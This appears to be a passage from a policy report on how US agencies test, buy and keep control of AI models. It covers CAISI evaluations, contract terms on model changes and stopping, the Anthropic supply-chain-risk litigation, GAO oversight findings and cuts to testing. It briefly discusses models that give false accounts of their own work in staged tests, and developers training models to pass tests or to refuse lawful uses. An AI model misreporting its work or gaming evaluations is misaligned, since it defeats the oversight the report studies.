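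The evidence an agency lacks depends partly on how it gets its model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the agency can keep an exact copy, so nobody can change the version it uses without its knowledge. The agency can also examine the model's internal activity, but it may still know very little about the training data.

### Who runs the tests

The agency has to do most of the operational testing because it has the reports, the analysts and the staff who would stop the tool. Developers can test their models far more extensively before release, but they usually don't know what an intelligence agency's reports look like. They also have a commercial interest in good results.

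The predecessor of CAISI, NIST's evaluation center, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports, citing a spokesperson, that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda.

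The agreements let the government evaluate models before public release and after deployment. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

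This is better access than an ordinary customer has, though the announcement doesn't mention the deeper access that Apollo Research wants, such as access to a model's unedited reasoning and internal activity. The agreements are also voluntary. According to NIST, the evaluations that the center itself leads are unclassified and focus on dangerous capabilities.

Testing a model without its safeguards helps evaluators learn the worst it could do, but the summary tool will run with its safeguards on. A model that gives no useful help with a chemical weapon may still leave out half the caveats when it summarizes a report. An agency can put the center's results in its file as evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it needs its own trials for reliability and drills for governability.

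The center's agreement with the General Services Administration comes closer to what agencies need. According to NIST, it supports evaluation at the point of purchase for USAi, the platform for civilian agencies. Testing a model once for many buyers would avoid much repeated work. Each agency would still have to test its own use of the model, because agencies may add different documents, instructions and permissions.

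The center's independence has come into question. In November 2026, the Associated Press said in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) that the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Agencies should want to know who decides which models the center tests and which findings it releases, although this arrangement doesn't invalidate any test result. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but had not published it by September. This made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests cover reliability or control.

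Outside evaluators can examine the agency's work as well as the model. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from an audit, which in their usage mainly judges a system's results after deployment. Assurance also examines how people built and managed the system, and continues throughout its life. Their evaluators interview everyone from leaders to affected communities, compare each stage of the work with a list of good practices and recommend improvements in a standard report.

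Kim and colleagues tried a process review on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing aid, and interviewed six experts about the method. The trials found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging for an agency with a similar document tool. But two trials are too few to show that the method makes systems more reliable, and they don't try to prove that good practices cause good results. An agency should therefore use process reviews to find neglected work, such as a stop procedure that nobody has rehearsed, and still ask for test results.

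Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits, so an agency that has to approve a tool this winter can't count on having the findings.

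## How contracts bind developers, and who may change or switch off a model

Federal policies on reliability and governability bind agencies, so an agency that needs evidence, notice or help from a developer usually has to require it in a contract. If the contract for the summary tool doesn't cover model changes, the developer can replace the model at any time without breaching it, and the agency's test results will then be out of date.

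### How an agency's requirement becomes a developer's duty

An agency first states what it needs in a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. Bidders then know what they will have to prove and can price it in. The contract turns those needs into duties, and the agency runs an acceptance test before it takes the product. For the summary tool, the main terms could look like this:

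| Contract term | What it could require | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | Bidders report how often their model fails on long reports and scanned tables | Reliability |
| Acceptance test | No more than a stated number of failures on reports the developer has never had | Reliability |
| Documentation | The developer hands over its own test results, known limits and version history | Both |
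| Notice of change | 30 days' warning of a new model, and one day's warning of a serious fault | Both |
| Stopping | The agency can halt the tool itself, and the developer cancels any jobs left on its servers | Governability |
| Termination | An unannounced change or a second failed test lets the agency end the contract | Both |

A contract's exact wording matters most when something goes wrong. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, but must then pay for the work done so far. If it ends the contract because the company broke a term, the company may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. A developer could argue for months over whether its model met a promise to "be reliable", but has much less to argue about if the contract allows one changed meaning in 4,742 reports and graders have found six.

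The agency often signs with a company other than the developer. An integrator, for example, might build the summary tool and license the model, and the agency's contract would then bind only the integrator. If the integrator promises 30 days' notice of a new model but the developer owes the integrator none, the integrator can't keep its promise. The agency should therefore require the integrator to put the same terms in its contract with the developer.

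OMB's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 covers the purchase of AI outside national security systems. It favors contracts that specify performance, continued testing and monitoring, protection against dependence on one vendor, and notice before a vendor adds new AI features. It also bars vendors from training public models on an agency's nonpublic data without consent. It sets no error rates, so each agency has to set its own.

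The General Services Administration, whose standing contracts many agencies use, proposed its own AI clause in March 2026. The draft would limit how vendors use government data and let the government use a model for any lawful purpose. Neither provision would make a model more accurate or easier to stop. Contracting officers should check the current text before relying on the clause.

### Terms about truth and political neutrality

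Other procurement rules are about a model's politics. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That December, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 on how to apply them. Agencies must obtain documents such as the developer's usage policy and a model card, which summarizes how a model was built and tested. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles.

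The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates attached to it. Program staff use the first to choose how much information to demand, and the other two for wording in the solicitation and the contract. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but staff can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. In the guidance, the Pentagon also recognizes that a contractor far removed from the original developer will have less information to give.

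The truth-seeking principle overlaps with reliability. Under the president's order, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A summary tool that describes an unconfirmed missile test as confirmed arguably violates this principle. But the principle sets no limit on errors, and it doesn't cover a tool that drops the last twenty pages of a report.

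Ideological neutrality is a separate principle that forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model can meet this requirement and still be wrong half the time. Neither principle gives anyone a way to stop a model.

Unlike reliability, neutrality has a ready-made penalty. The president's order calls for contracts that charge the vendor the cost of decommissioning a model if the agency ends the contract over noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem. An agency that wants the same remedy for a model that exceeds its error limit has to write it into the contract.

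The Pentagon also gives measured reliability less priority than two other criteria. In the AI strategy of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth named two "primary" criteria for buying models. One is "model objectivity", for which the CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks. The other is whether a vendor can deliver its latest model within 30 days of public release. A program office can still add an error limit, but the strategy doesn't make one a primary criterion.

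### Failure rates in prototype agreements

Apollo Research proposes that the Pentagon write acceptable failure rates into its prototype agreements with developers. Under these agreements, the department pays a company to adapt and try out a technology without having to follow many ordinary procurement rules. If the prototype succeeds, the department can often award a production contract without a new competition. An agreed failure rate would help define success, and the developer would know it before starting work.

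The agreement would have to specify the test as well as the rate. Suppose it allows a model to give false accounts of its own work in at most 2 percent of staged runs. If that means the observed rate, a model with ten false accounts in 500 runs passes, though its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.4 percent. If the agency wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 2 percent, it can accept at most four false accounts in 500 runs.

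A model with a true false-account rate of 1 percent would pass that stricter test only 44 percent of the time, so its developer could reasonably ask for a longer test. If the test had 2,000 runs and allowed up to 29 false accounts, the same model would pass about 98 percent of the time.

Apollo Research's idea is good because it settles what counts as "good enough" before either side has results to defend. But it also gives the developer a financial reason to train the model for the test, so the agreement should state the kinds of scenario and the limit, while the agency keeps the scenarios themselves secret.

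### Any lawful use

In the same January strategy, Hegseth told the Department of War to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. The reasoning is that laws and the chain of command already constrain the military, and that a company shouldn't add limits that neither Congress nor the president imposed.

A use can be lawful even if no one has tested the model for it. A developer's usage policy partly describes where the product works, so removing the policy also removes a warning. An "any lawful use" clause can still be compatible with reliability. The clause sets what the vendor must permit, and the agency can still limit its approval to uses it has tested, though it then has to set those limits itself.

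### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's usage policy for defense customers barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two.

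After the January strategy, the two sides exchanged drafts of contract language. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but insisted that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

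The next day, President Trump issued an order to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, relying on two laws. The department's offices had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

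Michael gave several reasons for the designation in his assessment. One was that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law. He also believed it wanted a role in approving operations, and later explained that its leaders had suggested the department call them in real time for exceptions to the two limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised the question of whether the company would disable its software. He also cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's safeguards and parameters.

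Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei maintained that the company had never objected to any particular operation, and he offered to help the department move to another vendor. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

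Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, holds the opposing view. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the department and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the one before her. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, let the other stand while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.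 The two courts then reached different results:

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 procurement provision (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Kind of risk covered | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system | "Any person" manipulating a product to deny its function |
| Was there such a risk? | No, there was no reason to expect sabotage | Yes, and the company's motive did not matter |
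| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a refused contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The rulings conflict less on supply chain risk than their results suggest, because the 2018 law is broader than the one Judge Lin interpreted. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of that narrower law. The rulings do conflict over whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech.

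In September, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

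### Whose control governability protects

The 2020 principle of governability covers stopping a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't settle who may forbid a use the department intends. Anthropic's limit on surveillance mainly concerned intended uses. Its limit on autonomous weapons was partly a claim about reliability, which testers could in principle examine.

The evidence in court gave little support to the department's fear that Anthropic could shut off Claude remotely. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The company also could not see what users typed. A monitor in the government version of Claude recorded risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't read them and the monitor couldn't block anything. In mid-March, Michael warned in a court declaration that Anthropic might shut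 off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The argument about updates is stronger. A developer shapes each new version through training, and the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The department also demands the latest model within 30 days, which makes it more dependent on updates. Officials and cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, which should catch most ordinary declines in performance, but a deliberately hidden behavior is harder to find.

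However, this is true of every developer. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Excluding one company therefore reduces the risk of hidden behavior only if its replacement is more trustworthy. Excluding Anthropic does remove the risk that it would train future models to refuse tasks the department considers lawful. Testers can measure that risk for any vendor by counting refusals in an acceptance test, as they count other failures.

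President Trump's June 2026 memorandum covers all vendors. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or can "materially modify" such a system without federal knowledge and approval.

The sentence is ambiguous about whether federal approval excuses only modifying a system or also disabling it. The memorandum also doesn't define a material change, so it's unclear whether a security patch that alters one safeguard would count.

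The word "capability" causes a bigger problem, because a contract can forbid a developer from switching off a model but can't remove the ability to do so if the model runs on the developer's servers. Read strictly, the rule requires agencies to run important models on computers the developer doesn't control. If agencies accept a contractual promise instead, they are relying on the trust that broke down in the Anthropic dispute.

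The memorandum's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies also covers subcontractors. A single unapproved patch would probably not count as repeated conduct. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, for purposes such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

### Safeguard and threat

Suppose the summary tool's developer learns from another customer that its newest model sometimes drops the word "not". If the developer runs the model, it can fix the fault for everyone that night, but if the agency runs its own copy, the fault remains until the agency acts. If the fault affects 2 percent of summaries, an office that produces 200 a day gets four misleading ones.

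But a developer that can fix the model overnight can also break it, even without hostile intent. A rushed patch could make the tool worse on scanned tables, the company could go bankrupt, or an intruder could use the company's access to sabotage the model. Analysts might lose the tool during a crisis, when they most need it.

An agency can get most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger by requiring the developer to report faults while keeping the power to act on them for itself. The developer would have to report a serious fault within a day and supply a corrected model. The agency would keep its own copy of the tested version and decide whether to halt it, restrict it or keep using it with a warning. The agency would have to approve any new version before it went into service.

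Approval needn't take weeks, because six analysts spending ten minutes on each summary can run the 299-report test for a 1 percent limit in a little over a working day. A clean result may be enough to justify replacing a model known to be faulty while the full test continues. The contract should also require that the earlier version stay available for some months, in case the new one is worse.

These terms suit a system that people depend on for a mission. For a less important tool on the developer's servers, the agency might let the developer suspend service on its own in a few named emergencies, such as an intruder taking control of the model. The developer would have to notify the agency at once, and the agency would need a substitute ready. A second vendor helps in both cases, and the White House memorandum orders agencies to update their purchasing so they can quickly bring in models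 from several vendors.

Whether a vendor may refuse certain uses is a separate question. The department can choose a vendor that accepts its terms, and a vendor can decline to sell. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If other developers fear that designation, they may be less candid about what their models can't do reliably, which agencies need to know to define a safe use. The department could reduce this risk with a contract term that lets a developer report a limitation without penalty, even if the department decides to proceed.

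### The White House accord

Developers have also made promises outside procurement. Under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Anthropic is one of the six, so it is a partner in the White House's safety program while the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk remains in force.

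The commitments announced so far don't mention reliability in a customer's defined use, or a customer's ability to stop a model. "Internal controls" are a company's own safety measures and procedures. They might include rules on who can change a model, which would help with governability, but they wouldn't let an agency switch the model off.

The accord is voluntary, so an agency has no contractual claim if a developer misses a deadline or withholds an auditor's findings. The agency can create such a claim in its purchase contract by requiring the developer to share the parts of the audit that cover the model and to report any failure to meet the new standards.

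## How far agencies carry out the requirements

The best public evidence on whether program offices carry out reliability and governability requirements comes from GAO's October 2026 review of Responsible AI at the Department of Defense, which examined ten systems closely. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases (specific situations in which someone uses AI) as of February 2026. The officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

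### Answers about ten systems

GAO surveyed five armed services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Between June and August 2025, each answered questions about one use case. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of the system's requirements match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
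| Will its outputs get continuous monitoring after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Has the component set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in its guidance? | Nine had |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | Seven had |

The answers on monitoring and risk matter most for reliability and governability. Staff can't stop a misbehaving system if nobody is monitoring it, and an office that has identified no risks has little basis for choosing an error limit or deciding which faults to introduce in a drill. The tenets are six priority areas that the deputy secretary set in 2021 for putting the ethical principles into practice. The answer on tenets is harder to interpret because a system with no requirement that matches them could still have a strict error limit.

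GAO warned that the results don't generalize to the whole department. The ten cases weren't a random sample, and the survey included one case per component regardless of how many systems each component runs. Even in a random sample, four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

Ten cases are still enough to show that a problem exists. If four offices had identified no operational risks, the department has no check that reliably makes every project identify them by the time an auditor asks, although some of the projects may have been at an early stage. The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show how that strategy has affected testing.

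In written comments, the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where some of the most sensitive work happens. The Air Force reported that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Defense Department could make the tools available on classified systems itself, but improving transparency depends on what it can get developers to disclose.

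### Few people to coordinate the work

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. That is one person for every 126 reported use cases. The ratio exaggerates the problem because the division doesn't test most of these systems, but three people can't give much help to the offices that do. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still unfinished.

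The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where components can compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on competing work, including the toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out about other components' practices while building its own governance structure. The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter defining members' roles or how often it must meet.

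GAO recommended that the CDAO write such a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email, and GAO lists both as open. The department's response to an earlier review gives some reason to doubt that it will follow through. GAO had recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but had provided nothing further by September 2025. GAO's earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO has suggested that Congress step in.

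### What the January 2026 strategy changes

In the Department of War's strategy, Secretary Hegseth wrote that he wants new models in use within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the obstacles, and this reading fits the rest of the strategy better than the literal one, in which the department would remove obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test data.

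Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2020 principles, the manual on operational testing of AI and the weapons directive are department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of each. It presumably can't override the president's June 2026 order to test and evaluate AI. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering runs the board and also oversees the CDAO, so the same official is responsible for AI guidance and for waiving it.

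The strategy's measures of success could matter as much as the waivers. Hegseth ordered metrics for how quickly the main projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but none for failure rates. Usage and mission impact will mainly determine which AI efforts get more money. A summary tool that analysts like but that sometimes leaves out a caveat would score well on usage, and the omissions would count against it only if someone traced their effect on a mission.

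The 30-day target leaves room for serious testing. Four analysts could grade 3,200 summaries in about 17 of the roughly 21 working days in that period. But an operational pilot of the same size takes another 16 working days, so an agency can't complete the two stages one after the other in 30 days. It would have to get access to the model before public release, or run the pilot with the new model while analysts still read every original report. If the vendor released a new model every two months, grading alone would occupy more than one and a half full-time analysts all year for a single tool.

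### Whether delay is riskier than error

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which could mean how well a model does what people intend or how well the department's offices agree. He says troops shouldn't work with models that are "months or years old", and that the department will learn fastest by giving AI to operators and collecting their feedback within days. He made a similar case about weapons in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department should accept more failed purchases so that fewer troops go into battle with outdated equipment.

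Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, has defended the office's new place in the department as a way to "move much more quickly" (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). President Trump argued in the White House memorandum that competitors are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight.

Critics doubt that the department is weighing the two risks at all. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write in *The NDAA* that the strategy "seemingly prized speed above all else". They contrast it with a law that requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks this would reduce. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office "reckless and damaging" because they could expose troops to untested systems.

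Delaying a new model for testing can allow errors as well as prevent them. Suppose the summary tool changes the meaning of 1 percent of reports, or two a day in an office that produces 200 summaries daily. A new model would probably cut this to one a day, but it might raise it to ten. Each day of testing then allows one avoidable error if the new model is better and prevents eight if it is worse. Fielding the model at once leads to fewer errors on average only if the chance that it is worse is below one in nine.

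That threshold depends on the use. If a bad version of a targeting tool could kill the wrong people, even a small chance of getting one would justify a delay, while a brainstorming tool might need none. The main weakness of Hegseth's sentence is that it treats every use the same.

Operators find faults that testing would not reveal, but those faults can inform the next version only if someone records them. Three of GAO's ten respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Frequent updates also make lessons from earlier versions less useful.

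According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption. An agency that has its test reports, graders and stop drill ready before a model comes out can move faster than one that starts planning on release day.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, heads the independent Pentagon office that judges whether major systems work under realistic conditions. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions not required by law. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order reduced the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and projected savings of $300 million a year.

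The office has since regained some positions, going from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to an appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The appendix lists only 89 positions for May 2025, perhaps because it leaves out units that the reorganization abolished. A defense official said in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel on staff before the order. Whichever starting figure one uses, the civilian workforce had shrunk by close to half or more.

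The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, the office had almost four programs for each authorized civilian position in January 2026, up from two or three before the cuts. The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO did not identify a weapon for which this had happened.

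The cuts matter more for AI in weapons and for the department's test policy, which the office sets, than for office tools, few of which would have been on the oversight list anyway. The reorganization eliminated two directorates, one of which handled policy and emerging technologies. The office also gives little scrutiny to programs on the Pentagon's faster "middle tier" acquisition route, which new AI-enabled weapons could well take. In February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programs. However, the cyber assessment program, which had ten positions before the cuts and fell to a low of five, has recovered to nine.

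Outsiders have also lost easy access to the office's findings. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office pulled its public reports from its website in August 2026. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the site on August 17 but no longer linked, and it posted its own copies. The department described the removal as a security measure. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), quoting GAO's finding that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee testing.

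The test office also had to report to Congress on how the reorganization had affected its work, within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. It had not submitted the report by May 2026.

### Standards that the White House ordered

It is unclear whether ODNI has issued the AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies that the AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025. The plan set no deadline for the standard or for the revised toolkits. In January 2026, Hegseth told the CDAO to align all its existing AI guidance with his strategy. Officials later told GAO that the office's policy branch "plans to" develop new policy or adjust existing policy, which suggests the revision was unfinished when they spoke.

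The president's June 2026 memorandum did set deadlines, and all of them have now passed. Six of its tasks bear on testing:

| Task | Due in 2026 | What it could give testers |
|---|---|---|
| Updated weapons directive | September 3 | Current rules for testing and deactivating autonomous weapons |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | September 3 | Minimum practices and reporting duties |
| Roadmap for computing resources | September 3 | Plans for a shared AI test range, if Congress funds it |
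| Joint strategy for risk management and assurance | October 3 | Baseline security practices |
| Standardized test methods | October 3 | Common procedures across agencies |
| Training curriculum | October 3 | Users who know what their AI can't do |

It is also unclear how many of these the agencies finished on time. White House officials review the assurance strategy and the test methods before publication, and some of the methods may be classified, so an outsider can't easily tell a late document from one that is waiting for approval. Either way, a program office has to write its own methods or adapt older guidance until it receives the new ones.

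### What Congress has required

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, contains the strongest requirement for testing AI models. Under section 1533, the CDAO must lead a team that develops a standard way to assess the department's models, which must cover performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive this requirement, because it is in a statute. But Congress set no minimum level of performance, so the team has to decide what level is good enough.

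The timetable is slow. The department had until June 1, 2026 to form the team, which has until June 2027 to finish its framework. The department then has until January 1, 2028 to assess its major AI systems. If a vendor releases a model every two months and the department adopts each one, the department will have used about a dozen versions between the law's enactment and that deadline. The framework therefore also needs to cover updates.

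A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. GenAI.mil qualifies, but a summary tool for three small offices might not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A system that helps ten planners choose targets could do far more harm than a chatbot that helps thousands of people write emails, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much testing a system needs. The law tells the team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, which could make up for this weakness if the team also applies those levels to smaller systems.

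Under section 1535, the department had until April 1, 2026 to set up the steering committee that will assess, among other things, whether people can override AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of June 30, no public document showed whether it had done so, though the law doesn't require an announcement. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and it needs to meet only once every three months before its report is due on January 31, 2027. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the department's plans for the committee. Such requests may be the most practical way to keep the committee's work progressing.

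The act requires each intelligence agency to track the efficacy, safety and trustworthiness of its AI, according to the legal publication Lawfare. It also directs the intelligence community to set testing standards for common AI uses, scaled to risk. These provisions could matter a great deal if Directive 505's minimum practices lapsed when the president rescinded the memorandum they were based on, since a presidential memorandum can't repeal a statute.

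Congress was still working on the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 in mid-October. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. The reporting program would complement the framework, because a department that changes models quickly needs to learn quickly when one has failed.

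### Lessons from earlier purchases

Agencies could save much of this work by learning from one another's purchases. In April 2025, OMB told them to use an online repository run by the General Services Administration to share knowledge about buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published on April 13, 2026, found that four agencies weren't ready to do so: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration itself. Officials explained that their agencies' policies didn't require them to collect lessons from their purchases.

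The 13 purchases GAO studied, which involved 44 contracts and agreements, don't represent all federal buying. The finding about policies depends less on the sample, because a missing policy affects every purchase an agency makes. GAO named testing requirements and data rights among the contract terms agencies could have learned from. If one agency discovers that its contract gives it no right to test an updated model, the next agency may still sign a contract with the same gap.
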